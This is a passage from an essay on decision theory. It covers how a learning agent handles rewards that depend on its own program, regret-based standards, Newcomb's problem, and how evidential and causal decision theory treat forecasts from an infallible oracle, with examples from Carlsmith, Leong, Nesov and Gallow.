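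The theory also covers cases where the reward depends on the agent's own program. Suppose one option always pays 1/2, and another pays 1 if the agent's program picks the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew everything its program implied would know which option it was going to take, and would then prefer the other. The new theory avoids this contradiction. Taking the second option always brings 0, so any hypothesis that predicts more for it fails when tested, while the prediction of 1/2 for the first option is always correct. The agent therefore learns to take the first option almost all the time.

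Under many theories of learning, this agent does badly because it passes up a reward of 1 in every round. These theories use regret as the standard, which is the difference between what an agent earned and what it would have earned from other options. The agent could reduce its regret by choosing at random, if its environment couldn't predict the result. Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality requires this, and they show that minimising regret can mean minimising the rewards the agent actually gets.

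By the same standard, the agent learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem, because the promise of a million for doing so keeps coming true. Causal decision theorists will object that taking one box doesn't cause the million to be there. The theory also guarantees nothing about any particular morning. The driver is sure to learn only if she goes on flying forever, so the guarantee is of little use if she has one flight to catch.

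### A forecaster who is never wrong

Testing might seem unnecessary if the adviser were infallible. But a forecast can be perfectly reliable and still tell her nothing about the option she rejects. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a case in which the Yankees win 90 per cent of their baseball games against the Red Sox, and you have to bet on one of the teams:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
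|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | 1 | −2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −1 | 2 |

The Yankees have a 0.9 chance of beating the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins 1 or loses 2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins 2 or loses 1, so the Yankees bet is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 and the Red Sox bet is worth −0.7. Before you bet, an infallible oracle tells you whether you will win your bet. Whichever the oracle predicts, the Red Sox bet comes out 1 better than the Yankees bet. EDT therefore seems to recommend the Red Sox in both cases, although anyone who follows this advice loses nine times out of ten.

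Leong argues in *Oracle predictions don't apply to non-existent worlds* that this reasoning wrongly extends the forecast to bets you don't make. Suppose the Yankees are going to win, and the oracle knows you will bet on them if it tells you "you will win". It can then truthfully say so. If you were going to respond by betting on the Red Sox, it wouldn't have made that forecast. The forecast has to be right only about the bet you actually make, so it gives you no reason to think you would also have won by betting on the Red Sox.

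What the oracle says depends on the bettor as well as the game. Someone who always bets on the Yankees usually hears "you will win", and someone who always bets on the Red Sox usually hears "you will lose". For some bettors, the oracle has no true forecast to give. If the Yankees are going to win, and you would bet on the Red Sox after hearing "you will win" and on the Yankees after hearing "you will lose", both forecasts would turn out false.

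Nesov, who proposed the chicken rule, replies in the comments that you don't yet know which bet you will make. If the forecast is sure to be right only for that bet, it is unclear how to use it to compare the two bets. He suggests assuming that the forecast is correct for every bet you consider, just as you already assume that you might make either bet. This is a consistent way to deliberate, but it again leads you to bet on the Red Sox. Leong's reading gives better advice here, though it explains only how not to use the forecast.

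Another commenter gives the example of an oracle that tells you your taxi will arrive in one minute. You should get your coat, because the taxi will come whether you do or not. The prediction "you will get your coat in time for the taxi" is much less useful. Similarly, "the highway is clear" helps the driver choose a road, but "you will catch your flight" may not.

### Foreknowledge and causal decision theory

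In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow asks what CDT should recommend to someone who has heard from an oracle. Suppose a fair coin is about to be tossed, and you can accept a bet that wins $100 on heads and loses $50 on tails. The oracle tells you it will land tails. If you used the coin's chances, the bet would be worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = $25, and you would accept a bet you know you will lose. Gallow proposes holding fixed anything your choice doesn't affect, including future events. The coin will land tails whether you bet or not, so betting is worth −$50.

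The drawbridge is different because the device fires only if the driver goes there. Suppose it lets her through with a probability of only 0.4, so the highway is worth 4 and the local road 5. An oracle then tells her that she will catch her flight. If she is going to take the highway, the bridge will come down and she will get 10. If she is going to take the local road, the forecast is about that trip, and the highway would still have been worth only 4. If c is her credence that she will take the highway, its value under CDT is

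10c + 4(1 − c) = 4 + 6c

This is more than 5 when c is above 1/6. Under CDT, she should therefore take the highway if she thinks her chance of taking it is above one in six, and the local road otherwise. Under EDT, the highway is worth 10, and she should take it in either case.

Gallow discusses a similar case in which a poor man going into battle can spend his savings on armour, which raises his chance of survival from 10 to 90 per cent. An oracle tells him that he will survive. He doesn't know that he will survive whatever he does, so he can't conclude that he doesn't need the armour. If he buys it, it may well be what saves him. According to CDT, he should buy the armour if he is more than 20 per cent confident that he will buy it, and otherwise keep his money. Gallow thinks it is a flaw in CDT that its recommendation depends on what the agent expects to do, but points out that this also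 happens in cases without oracles.

The same method applies to the baseball bets, since your bet doesn't affect who wins. If the oracle tells you that you will win your bet, your credence that the Yankees will win should equal your credence that you will bet on them. If this credence is c, betting on the Yankees is worth c − 2(1 − c) = 3c − 2, and betting on the Red Sox is worth 2 − 3c. CDT favours the Yankees if c is above 2/3, so it gives someone who was already fairly sure of betting on them no reason to switch.

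Sometimes an agent shouldn't rely on the forecast. Suppose you can take either $1 or $100, and the oracle tells you that you will take the $1. Gallow says you should still take the $100, because the forecast hasn't changed what either option would bring you. If you take the $1, you may have known that you would, but you could have reconsidered, and reaching for the $100 would have given you good reason to doubt the oracle. Gallow compares taking the $1 because of the forecast to staying in bed because you know you will miss your meeting, when you know that only because you know you won't get up.
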